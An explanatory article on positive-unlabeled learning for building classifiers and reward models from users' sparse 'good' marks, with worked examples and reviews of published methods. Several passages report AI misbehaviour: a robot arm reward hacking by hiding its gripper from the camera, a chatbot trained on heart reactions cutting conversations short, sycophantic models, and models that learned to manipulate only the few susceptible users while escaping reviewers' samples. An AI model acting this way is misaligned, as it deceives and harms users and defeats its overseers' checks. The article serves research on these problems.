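Error counts don't work as a training loss for a network, because a small change to the network usually leaves the count the same. Training needs a smoother loss, and the 2014 method works only if A and B always add up to 1. The popular hinge loss breaks this condition because it grows without limit as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Du Plessis and colleagues compared it with a suitable loss on nine pairs of handwritten digits. With π at 0.9, the hinge loss led to errors on about 9.9% of examples for every pair, roughly the same as calling everything positive. The suitable loss led to errors on between 1.4% and 8.9%.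 In 2015, the same team published the general formula above, which works with any of the usual losses because it measures A and B separately.

### Why networks push the estimate below zero

The estimated risk can be negative, even though the true risk cannot. For example, a network could memorize the 1,500 marked conversations, accept those and reject the other 8,500. It makes no errors on the marked conversations, so A is 0 and B is 1. It accepts 15% of the log, so U is 0.15, and the estimated risk is 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.45. A perfect classifier accepts 60% of the log, so its estimated risk is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Training minimizes the estimated risk, so it favors the network that memorized the marked conversations, even though that network would reject nearly every good conversation it had not seen before.

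If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate has no lowest value. The network can keep reducing it by becoming more confident about the marked examples, because B grows with that confidence and is subtracted. A large neural network can memorize its data in this way, though a simple linear model usually cannot.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stop this by not letting the part that stands for negatives fall below zero:

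πA + max(0, U − πB)

The network that memorized the marks now scores 0, the same as the perfect classifier. When U − πB falls below zero in one of the small batches used for training, the algorithm steps in the opposite direction, which raises U − πB again and undoes some of the memorizing. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

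In tests on four datasets, each with 1,000 labeled positives, networks overfitted when trained with the unbiased formula but not with the non-negative one. The non-negative formula also beat ordinary training with a few hundred labeled negatives on three of the datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) replaces the maximum with an absolute value, |U − πB|. With this change, the network that memorized the marks scores 0.45, clearly worse than the perfect one. The absolute value needs no special training steps, and the paper reports similar or slightly better accuracy. The non-negative formula is still a common starting point. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), for example, adapts it to cases where one class is much larger than the other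 and some positives are hard to tell from negatives.

### What goes wrong when the inputs are wrong

An error in π matters less for training than the first table suggests. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that a classifier trained with an estimate π̂ behaves as if the class prior were

(2π̂ − π) / (2π̂ − 2π + 1)

If the true share of good conversations is 0.6, an estimate of 0.5 produces a classifier suited to a prior of 0.5, and an estimate of 0.7 produces one suited to a prior of about 0.67. With an estimate of 0.3 or less, training doesn't reward the classifier for accepting anything. When the true share is 0.99, estimates of 0.98 and 1.0 both give an effective prior of almost exactly 0.99.

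With the non-negative limit in place, that tolerance disappears when bad behavior is rare. If 99% of conversations are good and the company sets π to 1, a perfect classifier has U − πB = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The algorithm treats this negative value as overfitting and moves the classifier away from the correct solution. A classifier that accepts everything scores 0, so training does not correct it.

In less extreme cases, overestimating π can be safer than underestimating it. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with values of π up to 20% too low or too high, on datasets where 40% to 50% of examples were positive, and underestimates did more harm. On the set of small photographs, a value 20% too high gave the best result, perhaps because a larger π makes the limit take effect sooner and so prevents more overfitting.

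Unrepresentative labels are harder to deal with because the calculation doesn't reveal them. If users mark unevenly, everyday conversations might make up 80% of the marked conversations but only half of the good ones. If the classifier accepts 95% of good everyday conversations and 70% of good sensitive ones, it accepts 90% of the marked conversations, as before, but only 82.5% of all good conversations. The correct calculation is then 0.62 − 0.6 × 0.825 = 0.125, divided by 0.4, so the classifier accepts about 31% of bad conversations. The company would still calculate 20%, because it would use the 90% rate from the marked conversations.

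Changes over time can be easier to handle, depending on which class changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that ordinary PU learning with fresh unlabeled data is enough if attackers invent new kinds of bad conversation while good ones stay the same. The old labels still describe good behavior, and the new traffic contains the new attacks. If good conversations change, for example because the company adds a feature, the old labels are out of date.

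For that case, they propose two steps that use unlabeled data from both periods. The first trains a PU classifier on the old data and uses it to weight each old unlabeled conversation by its probability of being bad. The second trains a classifier for the new period on the new unlabeled conversations, with the weighted old ones as negatives. This works only if bad conversations have not changed. If both classes change at once, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

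### Three simpler methods

The company could instead train an ordinary classifier to predict which examples are marked good, then rescale its scores using Elkan and Noto's identity, which divides each score by c, the probability that a good example is marked. This is the easiest method to try, but a network that has memorized which examples are marked scores those near 1 and all others near 0, and dividing by c cannot correct that.

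The company doesn't need to rescale if it only wants to accept a fixed share of good conversations. Bekker and Davis point out that, under SCAR, a classifier trained to predict which conversations are marked can meet a target for all good conversations by meeting the same target for the marked ones. To accept 95% of good conversations, the company can choose the cutoff that accepts 95% of held-out marked conversations. It doesn't need π or c for this, but it won't know how many bad conversations the classifier also accepts.

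Another approach first picks out likely negatives, then trains an ordinary two-class model. In one version, the company would hide 150 marked conversations among the unmarked ones as "spies" and train a classifier to separate the remaining marked conversations from this mixed set. Any unmarked conversation that scores lower than every spy becomes a labeled negative. This method needs no estimate of π, but it assumes that good and bad conversations are clearly separate and that hidden positives resemble labeled ones. If users never mark conversations about a legal topic, a good answer on it could easily be labeled negative. The method also finds the most obvious negatives first, so the second model learns little about answers that are almost right, such as one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

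Some versions repeat the second step, adding the examples the new model rejects to the negatives and retraining, which can compound early mistakes. One stopping rule ends the process when the model rejects more than 5% of labeled positives. But if sensitive conversations are underrepresented among those positives, the model can reject a quarter of good sensitive conversations without exceeding the limit.

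The company could also treat unmarked conversations as bad but give them less weight. Bekker and Davis describe a method that weights each marked example by the unmarked share of the data and each unmarked example by the marked share, here 0.85 and 0.15. A kind of conversation is then accepted if users mark it more than 15% of the time. Users mark one in four good conversations, so more than 60% of that kind must be good, though the threshold should be 50%. If 95% of all conversations were good, the method would reject any kind that was only 90% good. The method is correct when good and bad conversations are equally common, or when no kind of conversation includes both.

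Du Plessis and colleagues avoid this problem by giving errors on labeled positives a total weight of 2π, the weight derived earlier for choosing among imperfect rules. When A and B add up to 1, this method is the same as the unbiased risk and needs the same estimate of π.

### When unlabeled data are better than labeled bad examples

PU training can produce a better classifier than training on labeled examples of both kinds, if there are few labeled negatives. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on the error that each method adds because its data are limited. The PU bound is lower when

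π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

where n₊, n₋ and nᵤ are the numbers of labeled positives, labeled negatives and unlabeled examples. The right-hand side is the uncertainty from measuring the loss on negatives directly, with n₋ examples. The left-hand side is the uncertainty from measuring it by subtraction. A large unlabeled set can make the subtraction more precise than a small set of negatives.

With π at 0.6, 1,500 marks and a sample of 10,000 conversations, the left-hand side is about 0.025, so the PU bound is lower if the company has fewer than about 246 labeled bad conversations. If reviewers judged 200 random conversations and found 80 bad ones, the company would be below this limit. With unlimited unlabeled data, the limit would rise to about 667.

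The advantage mostly disappears when bad behavior is rare. At π = 0.95, with the same amount of data, three labeled bad conversations are enough to make the ordinary bound lower. The negatives contribute little to the total risk, so a rough direct measurement of them is good enough, while the subtraction still includes the uncertainty from all the positives.

The PU method would not be the better choice either if the company had paid for labels in the usual way, by having reviewers judge random conversations. By the time the reviewers found 1,500 good conversations, they would also have found about 1,000 bad ones, well above the threshold of 667.

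These comparisons assume that π is known, the labels are representative and the model is not too flexible. They also compare guarantees rather than actual errors, although Niu and colleagues found that experiments agreed well with the theory. A company with a few labeled negatives can combine the ordinary and PU estimates of the risk instead of choosing between them.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

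Researchers first applied these ideas to reward models in robotics. A standard method from 2016, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a discriminator to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the behavior of the agent being trained. The agent receives a higher reward when the discriminator classifies its behavior as the expert's.

Labeling all the agent's behavior as bad works at first, when the agent fails at everything. As the agent improves, some of its behavior becomes as good as the expert's, but the discriminator is still trained to label it bad. It can do this only by relying on irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a video, so the reward stops reflecting success.

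In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treated the demonstrations as positives and the agent's behavior as unlabeled, and trained the discriminator with the non-negative risk. They tested this on a simulated walker and on a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object or stack two blocks, with 50 to 200 demonstrations per task. PU training made little difference on the walker. On the lifting task, it came close to the expert and learned much faster than well-tuned GAIL. It also did much better than GAIL at stacking, but fell short of the expert.

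On the lifting task, the ordinary discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected other demonstrations by the same expert, while the PU discriminator accepted both.

The same problem can arise when a company trains a reward model on responses written by experts. If the experts write in a distinctive style, the reward model can tell their responses from the unlabeled ones by style alone. The estimate U − πB would then be negative even on held-out data, which is a warning that the positives come from a different population. Using the non-negative risk can limit the damage. Xu and Denil put differently shaped background objects in the demonstrations and the agent's environment so that a discriminator could easily tell them apart, but the PU versions still did better than the ordinary ones.

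Their second design addresses reward hacking, in which a policy finds behavior that a reward model scores too highly. They trained a reward model on situations with known rewards, and a PU discriminator judged whether each new situation was close enough to those for the reward model to be reliable. If it wasn't, the agent received no reward. Without the discriminator, the robot arm learned to drop the object and move its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model still gave a high score. Adding the discriminator cut the reward to almost nothing as soon as the gripper left the picture. On the lifting task, the agent trained with the discriminator performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

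Both designs need π, the share of the agent's behavior that counts as positive. Xu and Denil chose a fixed value for each task by trial and error. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best, while low values made the discriminator classify everything as a failure and high values made it classify everything as a success. They acknowledge that fixing π is not strictly correct, because the share should rise as the agent improves.

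For a language model, the error could become large. Suppose training raises the share of good responses from 60% to 80%, and the classifier accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones throughout. It now accepts 76% of all responses. If the company still assumes that π is 0.6, it calculates that the classifier accepts (0.76 − 0.54)/0.4, or 55%, of bad responses. Further training would then make the classifier stricter, and it would reject more good responses as well as bad ones. The company could avoid this by having people judge a new random sample from time to time.

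A year later, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues used a PU reward model on stored data, which is closer to the company's situation (*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, 2020). They had 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four robot tasks. They used a random one in sixteen of the successful episodes as demonstrations and hid the outcomes of the rest, so SCAR held by design. Their system, ORIL, trained a reward model on this data, scored every episode with it, then trained a policy on the scores.

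The ORIL paper sets π, the assumed proportion of successful episodes, to 0.5 throughout. It reports that about 25% of the episodes were successful, although the number of demonstrations implies between 32% and 60%, depending on the task. The fixed value was therefore too high on most tasks, but ORIL still achieved returns 20% to 100% higher than policies that imitated the recorded behavior.

The PU correction accounts for only part of that gain. The table shows average returns on two of the tasks.

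| Method | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Give every unlabeled episode zero reward | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with PU correction | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Learning a reward without the correction scored 115 points higher on sliding and 24 points higher on stacking than giving every unlabeled episode zero reward. The correction added another 41 and 25 points. Another method of preventing overfitting, which stops the reward model from using the opening moments of an episode, did slightly better than the correction on sliding and much worse on stacking.

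### From robots to language models

In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models, training them to write like a particular user. They treated that user's texts as positives and other users' texts as unlabeled, since the user would also be happy with much of what other people write. They scored each text by how much more probable the new model made it than the original model did, and used this score in the non-negative risk in place of a separate classifier's output.

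The measure of success was how many words the output shared with what the user had really written. Two existing methods that treat other users' texts as plainly bad did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all five writing tasks, but adding the PU correction made the results better than fine-tuning on all five. For news headlines, the uncorrected methods scored 0.191 and 0.197, fine-tuning scored 0.203, and the corrected method scored 0.215. These are small but consistent gains on a crude measure. The value that replaces π here estimates how much users have in common, and its best setting was higher when the other users were more similar to the target user.

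*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) treats one answer from a larger model as positive and several answers from the small model being trained as unlabeled. The small model scores its own answers by comparing them with the larger model's, so the method needs no reward model. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) applies positive-unlabeled learning to medical reports, and Wang and colleagues use it to train reward models on reactions such as copying.

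### Text-quality filters

Developers have also used this kind of data to choose a language model's pretraining text. Most web pages make poor training text, and nobody has labeled them. A common solution is to collect documents that are probably good, train a classifier to distinguish them from random web pages, and keep the pages that score well. The collected documents are the labeled positives, and the random pages are treated as unlabeled rather than negative because some of them are good too.

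OpenAI described a filter like this in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. The positives came from Wikipedia, collections of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. The negatives were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. OpenAI therefore treated all unlabeled pages as bad, which is the simplest assumption. To let some unusual pages through, the filter kept pages at random, with a higher chance for higher scores, rather than using a fixed cutoff of 50%.

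Treating unlabeled pages as bad does little harm to a filter that only ranks pages if the chosen documents are a fair sample of good text, because the scores are still in the right order. But the filter scores good pages too low if they are of a kind that is unlikely to be chosen. Reddit users, for example, link to some subjects and styles far more than others.

In 2022, a team led by Suchin Gururangan measured this bias by rebuilding the GPT-3 filter and running it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger school or from a wealthier, more educated or more urban area. Its scores also did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as whether a news source is factually reliable.

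The non-negative risk would not have fixed this, because it also assumes the labeled positives are representative. A developer would have to choose the positives more broadly, or find out which kinds of good pages the selection missed.

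## Correcting for feedback that some good answers rarely receive

The developer of a text filter can choose a broader set of positive examples. A company that collects labels through a feedback button gets only what its users choose to mark, so it has to correct for their marking habits afterwards.

Suppose users are even less consistent than in the earlier examples. They mark 45% of acceptable everyday conversations and only 5% of acceptable sensitive ones. The total is still 1,500 marks and the label frequency is still 25%, so the Elkan-Noto correction divides each marking rate by 0.25:

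| | Marked | Share marked | Share divided by 0.25 | Truly acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1,350 of 5,000 | 27% | 108% | 60% |
| Sensitive | 150 of 5,000 | 3% | 12% | 60% |

A share of 108% is impossible, so the company can infer that users mark everyday conversations at more than the average rate. But it can't count on errors being this obvious, because with marking rates of 40% and 10%, the same calculation gave 96% and 24%, which are just as wrong but look possible.

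### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues describe how Meta trained a chatbot on feedback like this. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's responses receive one. The team assembled a million examples, labeled every response without a heart 0, and oversampled those with hearts to make up 10% of the data. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a response would get a heart.

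The reward model predicted hearts well, with an AUROC of 0.85 on later conversations. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But users gave hearts mainly in certain situations, such as bonding with the AI or getting help with personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. The reward model gave high scores to affectionate farewells and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the data with a safety classifier barely reduced its bias against valid refusals, so the team left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward model.

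The team trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on hearts, then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
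| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Both gains came with losses in helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues attribute part of these losses to a limited training budget, since training for one goal leaves less for the others, so biased labels may not explain all of the losses.

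The rise in "bye" is easier to trace to the labels. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive version learned to end conversations before the user had finished, and it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Dividing the scores by a single label frequency would not have fixed this, because a farewell would still outrank a correct refusal.

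### Counting each mark for more than one conversation

If users mark 5% of acceptable sensitive conversations, each mark represents 20 acceptable conversations, so the 150 marks on sensitive conversations represent 3,000. If they mark 45% of acceptable everyday conversations, each mark represents 1/0.45, or about 2.2, so the 1,350 marks on everyday conversations also represent 3,000, which is the correct total for both groups.

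Bekker and colleagues built a training loss on this idea, which they call propensity weighting. Let G be the loss on an example if the right answer is "good" and B the loss if the right answer is "bad". An unmarked example contributes B. A marked example with propensity e contributes

(1/e) · G + (1 − 1/e) · B

The second weight is negative, and it cancels the good conversations that the method counted as bad because nobody marked them. There are 4,850 unmarked sensitive conversations. Subtracting 19 for each of the 150 marks leaves 2,000, the true number of bad ones.

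To see that the loss is right on average, take a good example. Users mark it with probability e, so its expected contribution is

e · [(1/e) · G + (1 − 1/e) · B] + (1 − e) · B = G

Users never mark a bad example, so it always contributes B. When e is the same for every good example, the formula becomes the unbiased risk from ordinary PU learning.

Large weights also increase random error. If users mark each acceptable conversation independently, the estimate of 3,000 good everyday conversations has a margin of error of about 120, while the estimate for sensitive conversations has a margin of about 470. Bekker and colleagues' error bound for their method is too small here, because it uses the largest possible loss on one example and leaves out the weight of 1/e.

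Weighting cannot correct for a kind of good answer that users never mark, and users may almost never mark correct refusals. If they marked one good refusal in 1,000, each mark would need a weight of 1,000, and a single accidental click would add 1,000 good refusals that never happened.

The propensities also have to be roughly accurate. If the company assumed that users mark 10% of good sensitive conversations, it would count 1,500 good ones instead of 3,000. If it assumed 2.5%, it would count 6,000, more than the log contains. Halving the true propensity therefore causes twice the error of doubling it, which is consistent with Bekker and colleagues' warning about underestimates.

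*Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) points out that the method needs propensities only for the labeled examples. The company could estimate them by having reviewers judge 100 random conversations on each topic. If 60 of the sensitive ones were acceptable, the log would contain about 3,000 acceptable sensitive conversations, and 150 marks would mean a propensity of 5%. With sampling error, the estimate would range from about 4% to 6%, which is accurate enough to remove most of the original mistake.

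### Learning the propensities from the log

A company that cannot have anyone read its conversations might try to estimate the propensities from the marks. Since a missing mark can mean either that the answer was bad or that the user was reluctant to mark it, Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than acceptability does. Here, the propensity might depend only on the topic, while acceptability depends on the full text.

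With only two topics, the company could treat each as a separate dataset. Marking is random within a topic, so the estimators that assume SCAR apply, along with their other requirements, such as a kind of conversation that is always acceptable. Splitting the data becomes impractical with many features, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Bekker and colleagues therefore train two models together, a classifier f(x) for acceptability and a propensity model e(x) that sees only the chosen features:

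1. Train a first classifier by treating unmarked examples as bad, and use it to start the propensity model.
2. Calculate the probability that each unmarked example is good, which is f(1 − e) / (1 − fe).
3. Retrain the classifier, counting each unmarked example partly as good and partly as bad according to that probability.
4. Retrain the propensity model to predict marks, giving each example a weight equal to its probability of being good.
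5. Repeat from step 2 until the models stop changing.

For sensitive conversations with f = 0.6 and e = 0.05, the formula in step 2 gives the probability that an unmarked conversation is good as 0.57/0.97, or 59%. For everyday conversations, where users mark good answers more often, the probability is only 45%.

They tested the procedure, SAR-EM, on eight datasets of text, images and tables. They added artificial features to each dataset to set the propensity between 0.2 and 0.8, and identified these features to the method. SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR and better than treating unlabeled examples as bad. On some datasets, treating unlabeled examples as bad beat the SCAR methods, which can accept the right number of examples but from the wrong part of the data.

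The evidence that SAR-EM recovered the propensities is weaker. Bekker and colleagues call the estimates very accurate because the mean squared error was below 0.1 on all but one dataset. Always guessing 0.5 would also have kept the error below 0.1, since every propensity was within 0.3 of 0.5, which makes the squared error at most 0.09. Many of the errors were close to zero, though, which a constant guess of 0.5 would not achieve.

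A company would also have to pick the right features. If it assumed that marking depends only on topic, but users also mark cheerful answers more often, the classifier would learn to rate cheerful answers as better.

### ImplicitRM

In 2026, Wang and colleagues brought a similar procedure to reward models for language models. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts responses into four hidden groups according to whether the user was satisfied and whether the user was inclined to react. A mark, such as copying the response, appears only when both are true. The other three groups all look the same in the log. With the true values for sensitive conversations, and assuming that satisfaction and the inclination to react are independent within the topic, the unmarked ones would divide as follows:

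| Hidden group | Share of unmarked sensitive conversations |
|---|---|
| Satisfied, not inclined to react | 59% |
| Dissatisfied, not inclined to react | 39% |
| Dissatisfied, but inclined to react | 2% |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates satisfaction and becomes the reward model, and the other estimates the inclination to react. For each batch of responses, the method uses the networks' current estimates to calculate how likely each unmarked response is to belong to each group. It then holds those probabilities fixed while it updates both networks.

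Wang and colleagues prove that the reward model's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because calculating them requires knowing how likely each response is to satisfy the user, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. Bekker and colleagues had already considered a loss of this form, calculated from the classifier's own predictions, and advised against relying on it. A classifier that predicts that every example is good has zero loss, because the loss then treats every unmarked example as certainly good. When good and bad examples overlap, they recommend retraining the classifier with weights based on the learned propensities.

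The table adds the non-negative PU risk to the earlier comparison on three datasets of rated responses. It shows R², the share of variation in the true ratings that each reward model's scores explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked responses treated as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Non-negative PU risk | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

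The older PU method achieved more than 80% of ImplicitRM's improvement on the first two datasets, but 40% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has ratings of how harmful each response is.

Wang and colleagues also tested two variants of ImplicitRM with parts removed. One assumed that no unmarked response had satisfied the user, and the other kept the propensity network from learning. The variants' R² fell to 0.22 and 0.24 on HelpSteer, 0.39 and 0.45 on UltraFeedback, and 0.65 and 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which figures belong to which variant, so the results don't show which part matters more.

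The team then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies, and had another language model judge their answers to harmful requests. These are the shares of answers judged safe:

| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, unmarked treated as bad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ImplicitRM | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B, unmarked treated as bad | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
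| Qwen3 4B, ImplicitRM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The team did not train a policy with the non-negative PU risk, but the strongest other methods they tried scored between the two rows for each policy. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 1. The team did not report whether the policies still answered harmless requests.

The larger problem is the simulated feedback. The simulated users were inclined to react to every good response and half of the bad ones, and the team then hid some of the reactions at random. An inclination to react to a bad response does not show up in the data, so only the simulation's treatment of good responses matters, and every good response had the same chance of a visible reaction. This is SCAR, the assumption that ImplicitRM is meant to do without. Wang and colleagues attribute their lead over older PU methods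 to uneven reactions that violate those methods' assumptions, but these data satisfied the assumptions. The lead must have another cause, perhaps differences in tuning or in the class prior each method used.

The experiments therefore support correcting for hidden positives, but they do not show that ImplicitRM works when users mark everyday answers nine times as readily as sensitive ones.

### Telling quality from willingness to react

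There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that it can, because the log reveals only the product of acceptability and propensity. All four rows below fit the sensitive conversations equally well:

| Acceptable | Marked, if acceptable | Marked overall | Unmarked ones that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 12% | 25% | 3% | 9% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| 100% | 3% | 3% | 100% |

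Both of ImplicitRM's networks take the same features as input, so the method lacks the restriction that Bekker and colleagues rely on. Its equations also treat the networks identically, so swapping the satisfaction network with the reaction network would leave every formula unchanged, and nothing in the training would show which one had learned which quantity. If they started with identical weights, they would remain identical, and each would tend toward the square root of the marking rate. The company would then estimate that 52% of answers in everyday conversations and 17% in sensitive ones are acceptable. In practice the networks start from different random weights, so which of the equally good solutions they reach depends on those weights and not on quality.

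Search engines have a similar problem, because a user clicks on a result only after noticing it and finding it relevant. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when click data can separate relevance from the chance of being noticed. They use a graph with a point for each condition that affects whether people notice a result, such as its position on the page. Two points are connected if the same result has appeared under both conditions. The relative relevance of the results can be determined from clicks if and only if every point can be reached from every other through these connections.

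In the company's log, the conditions are topics, and a question about medication never appears as an everyday question. To connect the two topics, the company needs a kind of response that is equally good in both. A polite reply to "thank you" might qualify. If users marked 40.5% of such replies in everyday conversations and 4.5% in sensitive ones, their propensity to mark good responses would be nine times as high in everyday conversations. The overall marking rates, 27% and 3%, have the same ratio, so the same share of conversations must be acceptable in both topics. The company still wouldn't know whether that share is 60% or 30%, but it could rank conversations correctly, and it could estimate the share by judging a small sample.

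When the points are not all connected, Chen and colleagues suggest either showing some results under a new condition or assuming that two conditions have the same effect. That assumption is reasonable for similar topics, such as medication and other health questions, but making it for everyday and sensitive conversations would bring back the estimates of 108% and 12%.

If the company enlarged the feedback button for a random half of its users, marks might double on both topics, leaving the ratio at nine to one. It would learn more by requiring a rating in a random sample of conversations before the user could continue. Everyone asked would then answer, although some would click anything to get past the question.

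*Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* mentions other assumptions that researchers have tried. One is that the propensity rises with acceptability, but this does not fit users who avoid the button on sensitive topics. Another is that the propensity follows a formula with a few unknown parameters.

The ambiguity also affects a reward model that only compares responses to the same prompt, such as a refusal and a cheerful answer. If users mark one kind nine times as often as the other, we cannot tell from the marks alone whether that kind is nine times as likely to be good or whether users are just more likely to mark it when it is good. To find out, someone has to judge a sample of refusals on their merits.

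### When users like bad answers

All of these corrections assume that a marked answer is good. Wang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of ImplicitRM, with accidental clicks as their example. Accidental clicks are probably the milder problem because they fall on all sorts of answers, whereas a user who sincerely likes a harmful answer creates a labeling error with a pattern that a model can learn.

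*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment on flattering advice about conflicts with other people. When the assistant was not designed to seem human, flattery raised users' ratings of response quality by about 0.6 points and their stated likelihood of returning by about 0.8 points. It also made them 2.1 points more convinced that they had been right and 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects on quality ratings and likelihood of returning were smaller when the assistant seemed more human.

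Data from a real service show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude and looked for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting a message to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the advice or adopted its value judgments and there were signs of harm, often including regret. Users may therefore rate an answer honestly before they can know it was bad.

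The same researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful reliance on the assistant, sampled up to 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Its choices included about as many harmful responses as random selection would have, so they neither reflected the users' apparent preference for such responses nor corrected for it.

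Propensity weighting can make mistaken likes more damaging. Suppose users also mark 2% of unacceptable sensitive conversations, perhaps the most flattering ones. This adds only 40 marks to the 150 correct ones, but each mark counts as 20 good conversations. The company would therefore estimate that 3,800 of the 5,000 sensitive conversations are acceptable, or 76% instead of 60%. The same 40 mistakes among everyday marks would add only about 89 conversations to the estimate. Checking the marks with the largest weights first therefore makes sense, and reviewers who spent five minutes on each could read all 190 marked sensitive conversations in about 16 hours.

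In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too eager to please. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI concludes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Tests with a small group of users had looked positive, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The user tests relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to catching its faults.

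A policy can also learn to behave badly only with users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated feedback in which as few as 2% of users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If the company's policy manipulated 2% of its users, a random sample of 200 conversations would include about four such cases, which reviewers could easily dismiss as isolated mistakes.

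## Training the model on good responses, with or without unlabeled ones as contrast

A company can skip the classifier and the reward model and train its assistant directly to imitate the responses in the 1,500 conversations that users marked good. Imitation includes no examples of what to avoid, so several methods add unlabeled responses as a contrast and lower their probability.

### How imitation changes the other responses

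Suppose the policy has three possible responses to a question about a medicine. A gives the right dose, B gives the same dose in different words, and C gives ten times the dose. The policy assigns each response a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C))

If only A's score rises, the probabilities of B and C shrink by the same factor, so the odds of C relative to B stay the same. C becomes less likely only because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

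Fine-tuning on A raises A's score in proportion to 1 − p(A) and lowers the score of each of the other two responses in proportion to that response's probability. The table compares one step of fine-tuning on A with a step of the same size that lowers C's score directly.

| Response | Before | After imitating A | After lowering C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 50% | 68% | 62% |
| B (good) | 30% | 18% | 31% |
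| C (bad) | 20% | 14% | 7% |

Training the model to imitate A lowers the probability of the good response B more than that of the bad response C, because B was more likely to begin with. Directly lowering C cuts its probability by two thirds and makes both good responses more likely. A real model applies the softmax to one token at a time, so a demonstration with the right digit lowers the probability of the wrong digit at that point, but no more than that of any other token that was equally likely.

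This would not matter if the data had many good responses to every prompt. Fine-tuning reaches its optimum when the policy gives each response the same probability as the training data do, which for C is zero because C never appears there. But few of the 1,500 marked conversations share a prompt, so the probability the model gives C depends on what it generalizes from other prompts.

Imitation also reproduces any bias in which good responses users mark. Suppose half of the good responses to a certain kind of request are direct answers and half are correct refusals, and users mark the answers four times as often as the refusals. Then 80% of the marked responses are answers, and a policy that matches those proportions refuses 20% of the time instead of 50%.

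### Training on responses that passed a check

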